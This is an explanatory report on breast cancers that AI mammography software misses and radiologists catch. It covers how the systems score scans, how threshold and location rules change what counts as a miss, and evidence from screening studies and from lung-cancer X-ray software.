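# Cancers that AI misses and radiologists catch: causes and how to investigate them

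## What an AI reader does with a scan and what counts as a miss

Screening mammography is the X-ray examination of women without symptoms to find breast cancer while it is still small. Radiologists have traditionally read the images by eye. In recent years, several companies have sold artificial intelligence (AI) software that analyses the same images and scores how suspicious they look, and some screening programmes now rely on it for part of the work. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) note in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings* that Stockholm and Copenhagen have gone from two radiologists per examination to one radiologist with AI support.

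Sometimes the software gives a low score to a cancer that a radiologist sees, and often nobody can say why. In this report, an AI-missed cancer is a confirmed cancer that the system scored below its threshold or marked in the wrong place. It is a human-caught miss if a human reader identified it on the same examination. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, where programmes read very large numbers of examinations and can find out later which women had cancer.

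### From four images to one score

A standard mammography examination consists of four images, two of each breast. The craniocaudal view shows the breast from above, and the mediolateral oblique view shows it at an angle from the side. The machine sends the images as digital files to the AI system, which prepares them before analyzing them. An earlier regulatory summary for Transpara, a widely studied Dutch product, lists a separate pre-processing component (Innolitics hosts a copy online). Pre-processing usually separates the breast from the background and brings images from different machines to a common brightness scale. Many systems also shrink the images because each has millions of pixels.

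The prepared images then go into a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers called weights. In the convolutional networks common in this field, early operations slide small filters across the image to detect edges and spots, and later operations combine the results into larger patterns. Developers train the network on examinations with known outcomes. For each example, the network computes a score, and the training procedure measures how far it is from the correct label and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many repetitions, the scores for cancers become more distinct from those for normal breasts. Because nobody writes rules for what a tumour looks like, investigators can't explain a miss by looking up a rule.

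The training sets are large, but few of the mammograms show cancer. *Dual-modality CAD for breast cancer screening* reports that the developers of MammoScreen, another commercial system, used more than 300,000 mammograms, of which about 10,000 showed proven cancers. Some of MammoScreen's networks analyze single images, and others analyze the symmetry between views. ScreenPoint Medical trained Transpara on biopsy-proven cancers, benign abnormalities and normal tissue, according to the company's summary, which the American device regulator published on clearing version 2.1.0 (FDA, 2024).

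Transpara searches each view for specks of calcium and soft-tissue lesions, combines the findings into suspicious regions and gives each region a score from 1 to 100. It then converts the highest region score across all views into an examination score from 1 to 10, using a look-up table that the company does not publish. Alström and colleagues cite a personal communication for this last step. Lunit INSIGHT MMG, a Korean product, produces a heatmap over the image and an abnormality score from 0 to 100, and researchers commonly use the highest score among the views as the patient's score. In both cases, a single region determines the result. An examination can therefore get a high score because of something harmless in the left breast while a cancer in the right breast gets a very low one.

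The software flags a case when its score is above a set threshold. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* used Lunit's software with a threshold of 10, which corresponded to a sensitivity of about 90% in the system's own tuning data. Roughly one in ten of the cancers in those data therefore scored too low to be flagged. Depending on the programme, the radiologist may see no mark on the screen for an unflagged case, or the examination may go to one reader instead of two.

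### How a radiologist reads the same examination

Radiologists look for four main kinds of abnormality. The definitions here follow the American College of Radiology's standard vocabulary, as given in its *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025).

- A mass is a three-dimensional lump that shows on both views and bulges outward along at least part of its edge. Lines radiating from the edge make it "spiculated", a classic sign of cancer.
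- Calcifications are specks of calcium. Most kinds are harmless, such as the parallel tracks along blood vessels. Fine, irregular specks under half a millimetre across are more worrying, particularly when they lie in a line or follow a duct.
- An asymmetry is an area of gland-like tissue in one breast that does not qualify as a mass. If it shows on only one view it is frequently just normal tissue overlapping. If it shows on both, and is new or more conspicuous than before, the radiologist has to treat it with suspicion.
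- Architectural distortion is a disturbance in the pattern of the tissue with no definite mass. The Radiology Review gives the fuller current wording, which describes thin, straight lines radiating from a point, or a local pulling-in of the tissue's edge.

Breast density affects how easily any of these shows up. Fat looks dark on a mammogram, while glandular tissue, fibrous tissue and most tumours look white. The ACR scale runs from A, almost entirely fatty, to D, extremely dense. Dense tissue can obscure small masses in category C breasts, and it lowers the sensitivity of mammography in category D.

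Several of these definitions depend on comparing images. The reader compares one view with the other to tell a real lump from overlapping tissue, the left breast with the right to find an asymmetry, and this year's images with earlier ones to see whether anything has changed. In England, NHS Breast Screening Programme guidance (2024) requires services to have the mammograms they previously took of the woman available during reading, and to alert the reader to any symptom she reported or the mammographer noticed.

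The software often has less information than the radiologist. In the study of breast cancer survivors, Lunit's system processed each mammogram without earlier examinations or clinical information. Transpara 2.1.0 can compare a mammogram with earlier examinations, which seems to help. In ScreenPoint's own test on two-dimensional mammograms, its sensitivity at the strictest setting was 78.9% without the comparison and 82.7% with it. Having less information may explain why the software misses some cancers that radiologists catch. In *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers*, van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues (2025) collected cancers on which the software and radiologists disagreed. In some of their datasets, the radiologists had earlier mammograms that the software never processed.

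Many European programmes use double reading, in which two readers judge every examination, and England requires it. When the two disagree, a third reader or a small panel decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. According to NHS guidance, this third step cannot raise sensitivity, only reduce unnecessary recalls. But the third reader or panel can dismiss a cancer that one of the first two readers spotted, so "the radiologist caught it" may mean either that one reader marked the cancer or that the woman was recalled. Van Winkel and colleagues used a broad definition of "caught", including a cancer in their AI-missed group if at least one of several readers had rated it suspicious.

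### Four outcomes for one cancer

Showing that anyone missed a cancer requires evidence that it was there. The evidence used to decide whether a woman had cancer is called the reference standard. It is usually a biopsy for women with cancer and a period of uneventful follow-up for those without. Follow-up matters because some cancers are interval cancers, diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. According to the Radiological Society of North America's release *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* (2025), these cancers tend to grow faster and have poorer outcomes.

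Sensitivity and specificity summarise how well a reader or a system performs. Sensitivity is the share of cancers it flags, and specificity is the share of examinations without cancer that it leaves unflagged.

In a hypothetical programme that screens 10,000 women, 80 turn out to have cancer, found either at screening or in the following two years. Radiologists read every examination twice, while an AI system runs in the background without affecting anyone's care. Each of the 80 cancers has four possible outcomes.

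| | Radiologists recalled | Radiologists did not recall | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI flagged** | 54 (caught by both) | 8 (caught by the AI only) | 62 |
| **AI did not flag** | 10 (caught by the humans only) | 8 (caught by neither) | 18 |
| **Total** | 64 | 16 | 80 |

The radiologists caught 64 of the 80 cancers, a sensitivity of 80%, and the AI system caught 62, or 77.5%. Despite these similar sensitivities, they disagree about 18 cancers, of which the radiologists alone caught ten and the AI alone caught eight. The AI-missed cancers also total 18, made up of the ten human-caught misses and eight that neither caught. The eight that neither caught may include occult cancers, which expert readers cannot see on the image even when told where to look.

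Suppose the AI system also flags 496 of the 9,920 women without cancer, which makes its specificity 95%. Then only about one in nine of the women it flags has cancer. A proportion this low is normal in screening, where the disease is rare, and is why nobody sets the threshold low enough to catch every cancer.

The totals depend heavily on the follow-up. If the programme had counted only the cancers that its radiologists found at screening, the table would have included 16 fewer women. The radiologists would have scored 64 out of 64, and the AI system 54 out of 64, or 84%. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six studies of AI accuracy, two of which had a reference standard of this limited kind. The ten women whose cancers the AI missed and the radiologists caught are the same with or without follow-up, which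 is one reason these cases are easier to collect than the cancers that everybody overlooked.

### The threshold and the required location

If the invented programme lowered the threshold but kept the same network and images, the AI system might flag 70 of the 80 cancers. Six of the ten human-caught misses would move into the "caught by both" cell, leaving four, and two of the eight cancers that neither caught would become AI-only catches. Specificity could fall to 85%, raising the number of false alarms from 496 to 1,488.

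In real systems too, a higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more cancers. ScreenPoint, the manufacturer of Transpara, tested version 2.1.0 on 5,730 two-dimensional examinations, 750 of them with cancer. Sensitivity was 97.4% at 70% specificity, 95.2% at 80% and 80.8% at 97%, which works out to about 20, 36 and 144 missed cancers. These percentages may not carry over to screening, because the manufacturer ran the test itself and used a set with a far higher proportion of cancers than any screening population. Zeng and colleagues found the same trade-off when they pooled results from screening programmes for older Transpara versions. Raising the threshold from 3 to 9 on the ten-point scale reduced false alarms from 72% to 11% of all examinations, but increased missed cancers from about 2 to about 12 per 10,000.

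Researchers do not agree on the threshold for a flag, even for the same product. Van Winkel and colleagues followed Lunit's advice and treated scores above 10 as flagged. Han, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*, ran Lunit's software on 194 lesions that a radiologist had already judged suspicious. They found that a threshold of 63 best balanced sensitivity and specificity, while 35 was best if sensitivity took priority. A cancer that scored 30 would therefore count as caught in the first study and missed in the second, so it makes sense to report the score along with the verdict. The score also shows how close a missed cancer came to being flagged. At a cutoff of 10, cancers that scored 9.8 and 0.3 are both misses, but the first was nearly flagged, and van Winkel and colleagues found that some of their AI-missed cancers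 scored close to the cutoff.

Whether a cancer counts as missed also depends on where the software puts its mark. Suppose that in three of the 54 cancers "caught by both" the software had marked a harmless spot elsewhere in the breast instead. If the rule requires a correct mark, those three become AI misses that radiologists caught, and the count rises from ten to 13. ScreenPoint counts a cancer as detected if its system marks it correctly on at least one of the two views. The survivors study required both a score above 10 and a heatmap over the biopsied site. Researchers at Korea University also judged misses by location, and radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the AI missed in their study, according to RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*. Van Winkel and colleagues, by contrast, used the highest score for the case because their records did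 not include the cancer's location in the breast, so a high score for the wrong spot would have counted as a catch.

Zeng and colleagues point out that the field has no agreed standard for location errors and that studies rarely report them. It is therefore risky to compare two published miss rates without checking the threshold and the location rule each study used.

### Three candidate verdicts

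Once a human-caught miss is established, there are three broad accounts of what went wrong.

The miss may have been a chance error. The software normally gives the same score for the same file, so chance variation comes from the image, through random noise in the exposure or the exact position of the breast under the plate. Alström and colleagues tested how much this can matter with a phantom, an artificial breast, containing a spiculated mass of about 16 mm that radiologists said they would have recalled. They X-rayed it five times at ordinary clinical settings, changing nothing in between, and Transpara's score for the mass ranged from 33 to 56. If the threshold were 45, for example, the software would have flagged the mass on one exposure and missed it on another. The spread surprised the researchers, but five exposures of one phantom are weak evidence about real breasts.

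A miss may be the result of a technical fault. For example, a view may have been missing, the file may have been damaged, the machine may have been one the software does not support, or the system may have produced no result and somebody recorded that as a negative. The network then never properly processed what the radiologist saw, so the miss is not evidence about its ability to recognise the lesion.

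Or it may belong to a blind spot, a describable kind of case on which the system fails much more often than on other cases of similar difficulty. Difficulty has to be matched because small cancers in dense breasts are hard for any reader to find. If a system does worse on them than on large cancers in fatty breasts, that only reflects the limits of mammography. One case can suggest a blind spot but cannot establish it, because a blind spot is defined by how often the system fails.

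These explanations can overlap. If a network tends to score a certain kind of lesion near the threshold, noise will determine which of those lesions fall below it. Each miss is then due partly to chance and partly to how the network scores that kind of lesion.

A miss is unexplained when investigators know that the software missed a cancer but don't know why. A biopsy can prove that the cancer was there, and the stored score can prove that the software did not flag it, but neither gives the reason. In one example from RSNA's 2023 algorithm contest, none of the ten best algorithms recalled a 6-mm spiculated mass that was visible on both views and confirmed as invasive cancer (RSNA, 2025).

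## Which breast cancers AI misses and radiologists catch

Several research groups have collected cancers that AI software missed and compared them with the ones it flagged. The most detailed collection comes from Korea University in Seoul. In *Invasive Breast Cancers Missed by AI Screening of Mammograms*, Woo and colleagues (2025) ran Lunit INSIGHT MMG on the mammograms of 1,082 women diagnosed with a total of 1,097 invasive breast cancers between 2014 and 2020. Invasive cancers have grown out of the duct or gland where they started. The researchers left out ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early form that has not.

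A breast radiologist with 14 years' experience marked where each cancer was, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Study Reveals Key Traits of Breast Cancers Often Missed by AI Tools* (2025). A cancer counted as missed if the software scored it below 10 or marked the wrong place. The software missed 154 cancers, or 14%, by this rule.

Three more radiologists judged whether the cancers were "actionable", meaning suspicious enough on the mammogram to justify further tests. They did not know which ones the software had missed, according to Yee in *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses*. They called 95 of the 154 missed cancers actionable (62%), but this judgement was made for the study and doesn't prove that a radiologist had caught those 95 in practice. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the 154, which leaves roughly 100 that they caught and the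 software missed.

Radiologists who knew the AI had missed these cancers then gave a reason for each miss. Yee lists the reasons for the 95 actionable cancers. A blog summary of *Invasive Breast Cancers Missed by AI Screening of Mammograms* gives percentages for all 154 cancers, which convert to the counts below.

| Reason the reviewers gave | All missed cancers | Actionable | Not actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
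| Dense tissue over the cancer | 111 | 56 | 55 |
| Cancer outside the usual gland area | 25 | 22 | 3 |
| Architectural distortion | 13 | 12 | 1 |
| Faint, shapeless calcifications | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **154** | **95** | **59** |

Dense tissue is by far the most common reason, but the reviewers would not have acted on about half of the cancers in that row either. Nearly all of the cancers missed for other reasons were actionable, including 22 of the 25 outside the usual gland area. Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* lists the layer of fat behind the gland and the area beneath the nipple as the two most common locations. Position and distortion are therefore better leads than density for finding a weakness specific to the software, although the numbers are small and come from a single product.

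The reasons given for these misses are also opinions, from reviewers who already knew the diagnosis. In one published example, a 42-year-old woman had an irregular, spiculated mass of 1.1 cm. The software gave it a low score, while all three radiologists called it suspicious. The reviewers blamed the software's miss on the dense tissue lying over the mass, but the radiologists saw the mass despite that tissue, so density can't be the whole explanation.

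Miss rates also differed by tumour subtype, which pathologists determine from receptors on the cancer cells. The software missed 17.2% of luminal cancers, which respond to hormones (106 of 616), and 9.0% of HER2-enriched cancers, which carry extra copies of a growth receptor (36 of 398). It missed 14.5% of triple-negative cancers, which have neither feature (12 of 83), but that group is so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 24%. Receptors do not show on an X-ray, so the rates probably differ because the subtypes tend to look different. Sung Eun Song, one of the researchers, told RSNA that HER2-positive cancers often come with calcifications, triple-negative ones tend to be bulkier, and hormone-positive ones are more subtle.

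These rates may not carry over to other populations. Hall (2025) reports in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis* that more than 70% of the women had dense breasts. More than 40% of the cancers had the most suspicious rating that radiologists give before a biopsy, so the set included many obvious cancers.

### How often misses occur in screening

Woo and colleagues studied women already diagnosed with breast cancer. Other researchers have run the software on whole screening populations, which shows roughly how often a radiologist will see one of these cases.

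AI-STREAM, a Korean screening trial, provides one such population. Yee's *AI-CAD could improve breast cancer detection* describes a secondary analysis of 24,543 women, 148 of whom had a confirmed cancer after one year of follow-up. Lunit's software, again with a cutoff of 10, missed 15 of the 148 cancers. Radiologists had recalled 12 of those 15 women, or about one for every 2,000 women in the analysis. The software flagged five cancers that the radiologists had missed. Its misses were more common in dense breasts, and the researchers attributed them partly to its lack of access to earlier mammograms.

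The breast screening unit at Derby and Burton, in England, ran an AI product alongside its normal double reading from December 2023 to March 2024, without letting the output affect anyone's care. Three of the unit's radiologists, Puri, Bagnall and Erdelyi, published the results, which AuntMinnieEurope summarises. Among 9,547 cases, human readers flagged 139 that the AI did not, and eight of those were cancer. The AI therefore missed 8.8% of the 91 cancers the unit found in that period.

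Both human readers had flagged seven of the eight missed cancers, so these were probably not borderline cases that only one reader happened to spot. A strict threshold doesn't explain the misses either, because the AI would have recalled 13.6% of the women, against 3.2% for the human readers after discussion. The radiologists found no common tumour type or breast density among the eight, but with so few cases they could have detected only a very strong pattern.

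The most puzzling cases come from Malmö, Sweden. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020) ran an early version of Transpara (1.4.0) on 9,581 screening examinations, including 68 cancers that radiologists had found. The software gave just over half of all examinations a score of 1 to 5, which the researchers treated as low suspicion, and seven of these low-scoring examinations were of women with cancer.

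Three radiologists reviewed the seven cancers together. Six were spiculated masses, the classic sign of cancer, and the panel judged all six clearly visible. The panel had the pathology reports, which probably made the masses look more obvious than they would in routine reading. Three of the seven were slow-growing tubular cancers of 7 mm or less, but small size is a less likely explanation for the other misses, since three cancers measured 20 mm. One of the 20 mm cancers was occult, and radiologists had recalled that woman because of an enlarged lymph node, not because they saw the tumour. Lång and colleagues wrote that they were "not able to unravel why the AI system missed cancers".

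Zeng and colleagues included the Malmö study in their 2024 review of seven studies and 447,676 examinations. The pooled rates given earlier, 2 to 12 missed cancers per 10,000 examinations depending on the threshold, sound tiny partly because fewer than one examination in a hundred involved a cancer. The misses look much larger as a share of cancers. From the counts that Zeng and colleagues give for each study:

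- At a threshold of 5, Transpara missed 7 of 68 cancers in Malmö (10%) and 105 of 1,118 in a Danish study (9%).
- At a threshold of 7, it missed 9 of 114 in Germany (8%) and 13 of 113 in Spain (12%).
- At a threshold of 9, it missed 212 of 957 in Norway (22%).

In the Spanish study, the software flagged all 98 cancers that radiologists found at screening. The 13 cancers it missed were all interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening either. The Spanish researchers used version 1.6.0, which is newer than the version used in Malmö, and they set a stricter threshold. The populations differ and both samples are small, but the newer version may have been better, so an explanation for one version's misses may not hold for the next.

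### Features that go with a miss

Small size is the feature most consistently linked to AI misses. In the Korea University study, 82% of the missed cancers measured 2 cm or less, compared with 61% of the detected ones. That works out to a miss rate of about 18% for the small cancers and 7% for the larger ones. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the 95 cancers found at screening averaged 15.7 mm, while the eight that the AI missed averaged 10.4 mm.

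The evidence on breast density is mixed. Woo and colleagues found dense breasts in 85% of the women with missed cancers and 69% of the rest, and six of the seven Malmö women had dense breasts. But Derby and Burton found no pattern. In *Human–AI interaction*, all eight missed cancers were in the two less dense categories. Since only 15 of the 95 cancers were in dense breasts, that would happen by chance about one time in four. The results may conflict because the studies included different women, and a sample in which most women have dense breasts gives more opportunity to detect an effect of density.

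A third study links misses to both size and density, and shows how occult cancers can inflate a miss rate. Kim and colleagues (2025) studied 414 women recently diagnosed with breast cancer, and counted a cancer as detected only if the AI scored it as suspicious and marked the right place. According to EMJ's *AI Misses Nearly One-Third of Breast Cancers, Study Finds*, the AI missed 127 of the cancers, or 30.7%, and was nearly five times more likely to miss those of 2 cm or less. Two radiologists then looked for the missed cancers on a type of MRI that tracks the movement of water in tissue. One found 83.5% of them and the other found 79.5%.

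The MRI result is good evidence that MRI can find cancers the AI overlooked on mammograms, but it doesn't show that a radiologist would have seen them on the mammograms. Some of the 127 were occult, meaning not visible on a mammogram, and shouldn't be counted as visible cancers that the AI missed. *Mammographically occult breast cancers detected with AI-based diagnosis supporting software* describes a hospital where a single radiologist's reading had found no visible sign of cancer in 128 of 1,890 women diagnosed with the disease, or about 7%. As the title indicates, the software detected some of these cancers, so a cancer that one radiologist judges to be occult may still be detectable on the mammogram.

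The study by van Winkel and colleagues is the best attempt so far to ask a new group of radiologists what these cancers look like. The researchers ran Lunit's software on 1,829 examinations from six European centres, which 39 readers had interpreted in earlier studies. They found 34 cancers on which the software and at least one reader had disagreed. They excluded eight because files were corrupted or it was unclear which breast was affected. Of the remaining 26, the AI had missed 15 and human readers 11. Fourteen radiologists from nine countries then described each case without knowing who had missed it.

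The AI-missed cancers had a median size of 9 mm, against 21 mm for the human-missed ones. They were also less conspicuous. Radiologists saw no lesion in 29% of their judgements on AI-missed cancers, compared with 16% for human-missed cancers. They rated the AI-missed cancers "very likely" malignant 20% of the time, against 33% for the human-missed ones. Van Winkel and colleagues suggest that the software mostly erred in classification, giving the lesion too low a score, while humans more often erred by failing to notice the lesion.

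This evidence has some weaknesses. Ten of the 11 human-missed cancers came from one hospital in Padua, so the size difference could partly reflect differences between hospitals. The 14 radiologists also agreed poorly with one another about what they saw. They had no earlier mammograms, which the original readers had in five of the six datasets, and some of the cancers may have been visible mainly as a change since the last examination.

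An analysis by DeepHealth, which sells mammography AI, fits that last possibility. The company found that 39.0% of the cancers its system missed included an asymmetry, compared with 12.5% of those the system flagged. The missed cancers were also more likely to come from examinations that radiologists had read alongside earlier ones. The company says it had not explicitly trained the system to compare examinations over time or one breast with the other. This comes closer to explaining the misses than a link with size or density does, because the radiologists used information that the system lacked. But it is still an association, and the company did not show that the system would have caught the missed cancers if it had made those comparisons.

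### Many of the same features defeat radiologists

A blind spot has to stand out among cases of similar difficulty, so it helps to look at the cancers that radiologists miss.

Pillai, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the characteristics of screen detected cancers following discordant recall*, examined 104 cancers that one of two human readers had missed at an English screening service. Of these, 63% were small, and 54% were spiculated or ill-defined masses. The same description could easily fit cancers that AI misses. Brodsky, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *false negative review from the mammography audit*, list the signs that radiologists most often find when they review missed cancers, including subtle distortion, asymmetries that show on only one view, small lesions and isolated calcifications.

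The difference in calcifications may be real. They were the main sign in 38% of the cancers that Pillai and colleagues reviewed, but in none of the seven that Transpara missed in Malmö, where it gave a high score to every cancer whose main sign was calcifications. Woo and colleagues attributed only five of 154 misses to faint calcifications. That figure is probably too low as a general estimate, because they excluded DCIS, which often appears only as calcifications.

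The cancers that AI misses also differ in how easily radiologists catch them. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, the AI system gave its top score of 10 to 880 of the 949 cancers found at screening. Of the 69 with lower scores, 21 had been picked out by only one of the two radiologists, so they were nearly missed by everyone. For the other 48, both radiologists had selected the examination for discussion, so the cancer was presumably not very hard to see.

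Cases like those 48, the seven in Derby and Burton and the six spiculated masses in Malmö most need an explanation. Size or density may have contributed to some of them, but a feature that makes a cancer hard for every reader can't explain why the software failed where two radiologists succeeded. The features also overlap. Younger women tend to have denser breasts, and the missed cancers in the Korea University data were smaller, of lower grade and more often luminal. Comparing percentages can't show which of these features made the difference, and none of the studies matched AI-missed cancers with detected ones of equal difficulty. Later sections cover possible causes inside the network and chance disagreement.

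### Cancers that AI flags and radiologists miss

The software also flags some cancers that radiologists miss. The clearest example is a Massachusetts General Hospital study by Manisha Bahl and colleagues of digital breast tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional picture from X-rays taken at several angles. The study included 224 interval cancers in women whose tomosynthesis screening exams were read as negative by radiologists. The researchers ran Lunit's tomosynthesis software on the original images, and RSNA reports that the software marked the correct site in 73 of the 224 cancers (32.6%).

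The researchers counted a cancer as detected only if the software marked the cancer itself. In one case, radiologists read a 41-year-old woman's examination as negative, but the software gave scores of 81 and 75 to an area of distortion in her left breast. Ten months later she came back with a lump, which was an invasive cancer of the highest grade.

In the same study, the software localised 84.4% of 334 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, so it missed about 52. This result and the interval cancer result can't show whether the software or radiologists miss more cancers, because the researchers selected the two groups separately and their sizes don't reflect how often each kind of case occurs. It is also uncertain how many of the 73 interval cancers the software would have helped radiologists find in practice, because it also marked about one in seven normal examinations and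 a radiologist would have had to take the right mark seriously.

The study of breast cancer survivors from the previous section, *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*, allows a more direct comparison because it tested the AI and the radiologists on the same 454 cancers. The AI alone detected 66, the radiologists alone detected 38, and both missed 145. Breast cancer survivors in South Korea commonly have an ultrasound scan at the same time as the mammogram. Doctors could therefore find many cancers that the mammogram did not show, so the total of 454 depended less on what radiologists had noticed on the mammogram.

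### How human recalls bias the comparison

Most screening studies lack that second test. A woman has a biopsy only if a radiologist recalls her, so a cancer that only the AI flagged counts as a false alarm unless it is diagnosed later. Radiologists get a perfect score when a study counts only the cancers they found, as in the previous section's invented programme. The table shows the effect in real studies.

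| Study | Software | Cancers counted | Missed by AI | Of these, caught by radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lång and colleagues | Transpara 1.4.0 | 68 found at screening | 7 (10%) | 7 |
| Derby and Burton | Not named | 91 found at screening | 8 (9%) | 8 |
| AI-STREAM | Lunit | 148, with one year of follow-up | 15 (10%) | 12 |
| Larsen and colleagues, Norway | Transpara 1.7.0 | 957, with two years of follow-up | 212 (22%) | 99 |

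The studies in the first two rows didn't count the cancers that radiologists missed, so every cancer the AI missed was one that radiologists had caught. The Norwegian study, which Zeng and colleagues summarise, included follow-up. Radiologists found 752 of the 957 cancers at screening, and the other 205 were interval cancers. At a threshold of 9, Transpara missed 99 of the 752 but flagged 92 of the 205 interval cancers, for a total of 745 cancers against the radiologists' 752. Without the interval cancers, the software would have looked clearly worse than the radiologists.

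The 92 probably slightly overstate the software's performance. It also flagged about one in ten women without cancer, so it would have flagged perhaps 20 of the 205 even if it had responded to nothing related to the cancer. An examination can also score high because of a finding other than the cancer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one woman with cancer in her left breast had the top score of 10 because of a finding in her right breast.

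This bias matters for the Derby and Burton results. The radiologists there concluded that the AI was inferior to human readers. They reviewed 1,135 cases that only the AI had flagged and recalled one woman, whose tests were normal. But that review depended on radiologists looking at the same mammograms again, and the Massachusetts study shows that a cancer can be present on an examination that radiologists have read as negative. The eight missed cancers are still a concern, but comparing the AI with human readers requires follow-up of the women whom only the AI flagged. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation in South Birmingham, has a similar limitation because it used 78 cancers found among the 416 women whom human readers had recalled.

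The features seen among AI misses also depend on who found the cancers, because cancers found by radiologists tend to be the kinds that radiologists are good at finding. Spiculated masses are among the easiest to recognise, so they may be common among AI misses in Malmö simply because they were common among all the cancers found. To show that Transpara had particular trouble with them, a researcher would need to know what share of all the spiculated masses it missed.

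Longer follow-up corrects much of the bias, but it can also count cancers as missed when neither the AI nor the radiologists could have found them. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* covers 115,973 women at five British screening services, 2,001 of whom had cancer. Radiologists found 876 of the cancers at the original screening, 336 were interval cancers, and 789 were found at the next screening. A count based on human recalls would have left out more than half. But British women wait three years between screenings, so some of the 789 cancers may not have been visible, or may not have existed, when the first images were taken.

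Another remedy is to act on the AI's flags. In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, routine screening found 106 cancers among 10,889 women, and AI helped find 11 more, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. In a silent evaluation, those 11 would have looked like false alarms, at least until the women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening.

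### What the British trial should add

A much larger trial is meant to follow GEMINI, with a planned start in autumn 2025 and 660,000 women from across the UK, according to the University of Glasgow's *Can AI support breast cancer screening?* The trial will assess several AI algorithms to establish whether screening programmes can use AI safely and effectively. The UK National Screening Committee has so far judged the evidence insufficient in both quality and quantity. Like MASAI, the Swedish randomised trial covered in a later section, the UK trial mainly tests screening with AI, and explaining individual misses is not its stated purpose.

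Its size could still help a great deal with that. Radiologists caught a cancer that AI had missed in about one in every 2,000 women in AI-STREAM and one in every 1,200 in Derby and Burton. At those rates, screening 660,000 women would yield between 320 and 550 such cancers, compared with seven or eight in some of the studies above. That would be enough to examine cancers with distortion or in unusual positions as separate groups, although dividing the cases among several AI products would make each group smaller. The estimate also assumes that radiologists read every examination without relying on the AI. If fewer people look at the images when the AI gives a low score, some cancers that a radiologist would have caught will go unnoticed and uncounted.

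Including several algorithms and many sites should also help distinguish a weakness in one product from a difficulty that all of them share. Equipment may matter too. In an earlier study of 55,000 Scottish cases, the mammography machines and their software affected the AI's performance, and researchers had to tune it to the local setting to restore the expected performance. The first results will not include every missed cancer, because a woman screened in autumn 2025 is not due again until autumn 2028, and an interval cancer can appear at any time before then.

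## Missed cancers in other scans and by general-purpose models

Radiologists also use AI software to look for lung cancer on chest X-rays and CT scans, and for prostate cancer on MRI. If AI misses similar cancers in these scans and in breast screening, the cause is probably not specific to mammograms. The comparison is rough because most of the studies were designed to measure overall accuracy rather than to collect missed cancers, and several counted suspicious spots instead of confirmed cancers.

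### Lung cancer on chest X-rays

The largest group of confirmed cancers comes from LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five English hospital trusts. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reported that patients were not diagnosed sooner when AI moved abnormal X-rays up the reporting queue. The researchers also compared the output of qXR 4.0, software from the Indian company Qure.ai, with the radiology reports on 93,326 X-rays that family doctors had requested.

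Of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, 450 had abnormal results from both the AI and the human reader, 53 from the AI alone, 22 from the human reader alone, and 33 from neither. The AI therefore missed 55 cancers, about 10%, which is close to the rate in several of the breast studies.

That count of 22 is uncertain. Any abnormality was enough for an abnormal result, so a cancer counts as caught even if the AI reported only an enlarged heart. The readers could also see the AI's output, and without it they might have caught some of the 33 cancers that neither they nor the AI flagged.

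The trial's expert reviewers also judged individual findings, which gives some idea of where the software is weak. The table covers X-rays on which the reviewers judged the finding present, all from people later diagnosed with lung cancer.

| Finding | AI reported it | AI did not | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity (a hazy or white area) | 247 | 9 | 4% |
| Nodule | 65 | 20 | 24% |
| Cavity | 6 | 5 | 45% |
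| Enlarged hilum (the root of the lung) | 13 | 33 | 72% |
| Widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs) | 2 | 17 | 89% |

The software did far worse in the centre of the chest, where the heart, large vessels and airways overlap on a flat image. A missed finding is not necessarily a missed cancer, and one cancer can appear in several rows. The software missed 33 hilar enlargements, but only 22 cancers were called abnormal by the human reader and not by the software, so it must have flagged some of the 33 X-rays for another reason. Woznitza and colleagues write that the reasons for the false negatives still need to be established.

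One product's results may be a poor guide to another's. Ahmed Maiter and colleagues ran seven commercial products on 5,235 chest X-rays from a hospital trust in Sheffield. About 1.4% of the patients (roughly 70) had a confirmed cancer that was visible on the X-ray, at least in retrospect. AuntMinnie's *AI devices vary widely in lung cancer detection* gives sensitivities from 20.8% to 77.8%, so the weakest product missed about four in five of these cancers and the strongest about one in five. *Commercial AI varies in lung cancer detection* gives a sensitivity of 59.7% for the radiologists' original reports. Three products found more of the cancers than the radiologists did, and four found fewer.

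Some of the misses involved clearly visible abnormalities. An 86-year-old woman's X-ray showed the Golden S sign, an S-shaped edge that appears when a central tumour collapses part of the lung. Three products reported nothing. Another outlined the right area but labelled it as a collapsed segment and gave no other indication of cancer. In a 77-year-old woman with two nodules, a product marked the abnormality but labelled it as infection.

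*Navigating the Spectrum* (2024), a comparison of chest X-ray software with radiologists, reports a similar error, in which the software frequently mistook poorly defined lung masses for pneumonia. The software responded to the right part of the image but misclassified it, which van Winkel and colleagues suggest is also the main kind of error in breast software. The LungIMPACT rule would count such a case as caught, but the cancer could still be missed if a doctor accepted the label and treated the patient for an infection.

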